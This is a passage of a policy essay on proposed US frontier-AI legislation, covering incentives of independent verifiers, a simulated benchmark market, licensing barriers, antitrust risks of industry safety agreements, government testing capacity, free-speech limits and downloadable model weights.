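The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it thinks private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition gives them good incentives. Whether competition gives verifiers good incentives depends on who chooses them. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster wants a strict verifier, while a developer that wants to release a model soon may prefer one that approves it quickly.

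Credit ratings and car emissions tests are discouraging precedents for competition among assessors. In both markets, customers who wanted a good result could take their business elsewhere. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that emissions-testing garages in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby.

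With five customers, the pressure could be stronger. If three IVOs shared five developers, at least one IVO would have only one client, and losing it could put the IVO out of business. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lax IVO could lose its licence, but only after the government discovered that the IVO's clients had inadequate safeguards. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. These reports might reveal a problem in the market, but only after it had developed.

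The conservative newsletter amuse on X proposes letting a developer take valid test results from one verifier to another. This would make it easier to leave a slow or incompetent verifier, but also to leave a strict one. Assigning verifiers to developers would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones, and verifiers could still compete for appointments if the agency rewarded those whose findings held up when someone repeated their tests.

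### What a simulated market shows

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* models some of these incentives in a simulation from October 2026. Six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 simulated months. Each developer has abilities in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A benchmark gives each ability a different weight, and developers use their scores to work out which abilities to improve.

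The central measure is the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfies customers. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model scores 90 for coding and 50 for safety. A benchmark gives coding 80 percent of the weight, but customers care equally about both:

published score = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

customer satisfaction = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70

The benchmark therefore overstates the model's value to customers by 12 points. A developer that wants a higher score will spend its next million dollars on coding, even if customers would gain as much from better safety.

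The researchers then compared public benchmarks with ones whose questions and weights the evaluator kept private. Secrecy narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, because it also changed which abilities counted toward the score. Hassabis's plan to keep a regulator's tests secret would therefore not help if the tests measured the wrong thing.

The simulation has only one evaluator, so it cannot show whether competing verifiers would become stricter or more lenient. The researchers also built a mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs into it, and they offer its results as hypotheses to investigate, not as predictions. Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because a customer may be happy with an AI model that helps someone else build a weapon.

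### Would licensing protect the leaders?

Stigler would expect large AI developers to welcome rules that keep out newcomers. Regulation can have this effect even when it also makes people safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug works more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 drove out many smaller banks.

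The usual reply is that AI laws can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with size, and only developers in the top tier would need an IVO. If an IVO charged a hypothetical $20 million a year, its fee would be about 0.6 percent of the $3.3 billion that even the smallest top-tier developer would spend on AI annually.

Audit costs could be a bigger problem in the middle tier. A company could enter it with about $17 million a year in revenue if it also spent about $333 million a year on AI. A $2 million audit would take 12 percent of its revenue but again only 0.6 percent of its AI spending. A company with that much money from investors could afford the audit. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such requirements a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. Whether they deter anyone depends on the threshold and the price.

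A shortage of IVOs is a more serious barrier than the fee. The duty to hire an IVO would begin within a year of the government licensing the first one that could take a client, even if it were the only one. A developer that reached the top tier later would have 90 days to hire one. If every IVO were busy with established companies, the newcomer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for a delay it had not caused. Congress could fix this by suspending the deadline when no IVO is available and sending a government team instead.

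### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products can harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was too dangerous.

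On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case centres on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They also cite the July employees' statement as an earlier step.

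The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They would have to show that the companies made commitments to one another. Public agreement among several executives that slower progress would be wise is weak evidence of such commitments, but a shared timetable for delaying models would be much stronger.

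Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a law before they start working on safety. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on the subject. Companies can usually share a method for detecting biological risks with little legal risk, but agreeing on when to release their next models is far riskier.

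A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would give only limited protection, because customers can bring their own antitrust cases and claim triple damages. Congress can grant an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act contains no antitrust exemption, but Congress could add one that covers test methods and incident reports and excludes prices, customers and release dates.

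Government supervision can also protect an industry's rules from antitrust challenges. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could not face antitrust liability for fixing brokers' commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions. An AI body whose rules needed an agency's approval might get similar protection, although Congress should provide it explicitly. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no supervisor, so it could not rely on this argument. If the public needs developers to delay their models, the government can order the delay without any agreement among competitors.

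### Can the government check its delegates?

The FAA could take back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates because it had inspectors who could do the work. The FAA's nearest equivalent in AI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sexton considers its $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically, and says that people across the political spectrum agree it has too few staff. Two prominent officials, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had left by the time the FRONTIER Act reached Congress.

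The older agencies are much larger. In about 2024, before the recent staff cuts, the FDA had some 18,000 employees and a budget of around $7 billion. The NRC had about 2,800 employees and more than $900 million, and the FAA's safety office had roughly 7,500 employees and $1.7 billion. These agencies also oversee far more sites and products. Even so, the NRC had more than $16 million for each of the country's 55 nuclear plants, while CAISI has about $3 million for each of five leading developers.

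Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, the amount in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. That is $20 million per developer, comparable with the NRC. The Institute for Security and Technology expects most of the money to go to experts and secure facilities for classified work, because testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Rules that allow faster hiring would help, but would not by themselves close the pay gap with industry.

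The June draft would also have given CAISI a firm legal basis, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in one line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special salaries for experts, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

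Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, decide how to license IVOs, define which changes to a model are substantial and set up systems for confidential reports. She would then have to judge each IVO applicant's testing plan. Expert panels could advise her, but an agency that started with no staff would probably miss the deadlines or copy rules that the industry had drafted.

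Sexton proposes that either CAISI or licensed IVOs examine every frontier model before release. He objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide whether a model should go on sale. He accepts that a government examiner could be slow and open to pressure from the White House, and that IVOs could become rubber stamps because developers pay them. He argues that either would still be better than improvised decisions like those of June 2026.

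The Institute for Security and Technology sees a case for a government team while there are so few developers, but thinks a mixed system might suit AI if the number of models grows. It also suggests a limited extension when the government misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission to release. With enough money, a government team could test the most dangerous abilities itself and repeat a sample of the IVOs' other work, but CAISI cannot do this on its present budget.

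### Speech and the power to license a model

Developers might argue that requiring a licence to publish an AI model violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech in advance. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it abroad. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but limited its ruling to code that people can read. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion, so the question remains open.

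Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Unlike an algorithm, the weights don't express an idea that anyone can read. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and developers' lawyers would probably argue the case differently.

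Mark and Scher expect a licensing system with good procedural safeguards to survive even if courts treat releasing a model as speech. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Anthropic's draft bill fits this pattern well because it makes the government persuade a judge before it stops a model. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be more open to challenge if a court applied the film rules, because they escape ordinary court review.

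Congress would also have to grant the licensing power clearly, because courts now hesitate to find such major powers in old or vague statutes. Mark and Scher see slow rule-making as a bigger obstacle to model licensing than free-speech protections. They worry more about laws that would classify AI research as secret. Courts would probably treat these laws as direct restraints on speech and require proof of immediate and irreparable danger.

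### Foreign developers and downloadable models

The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to cover a Chinese developer that sells access to its model in the United States. A fine would be difficult to collect if the developer had no American staff or property. But an emergency order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, so the government might be able to act against an American cloud company that helped the developer offer the model.

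Downloadable weights are much harder to control. An emergency order would cover modified copies of a suspended model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. It would not bind a student who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. OpenAI can see how customers use a model on its own servers, but the developer of a downloadable model usually cannot tell whether someone has removed its safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that incident reporting would therefore exempt open models in practice. Researchers and companies that host these models could report some incidents, but they would miss private use.

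The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a substantial change that requires a new report, but the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day. A law could instead make the developer wait while an examiner tested the model with its safeguards removed. This rule would work for developers within reach of American courts, but a developer in China could still post its weights online. The United States would therefore need China's cooperation, or defences against the misuse of models it cannot recall.
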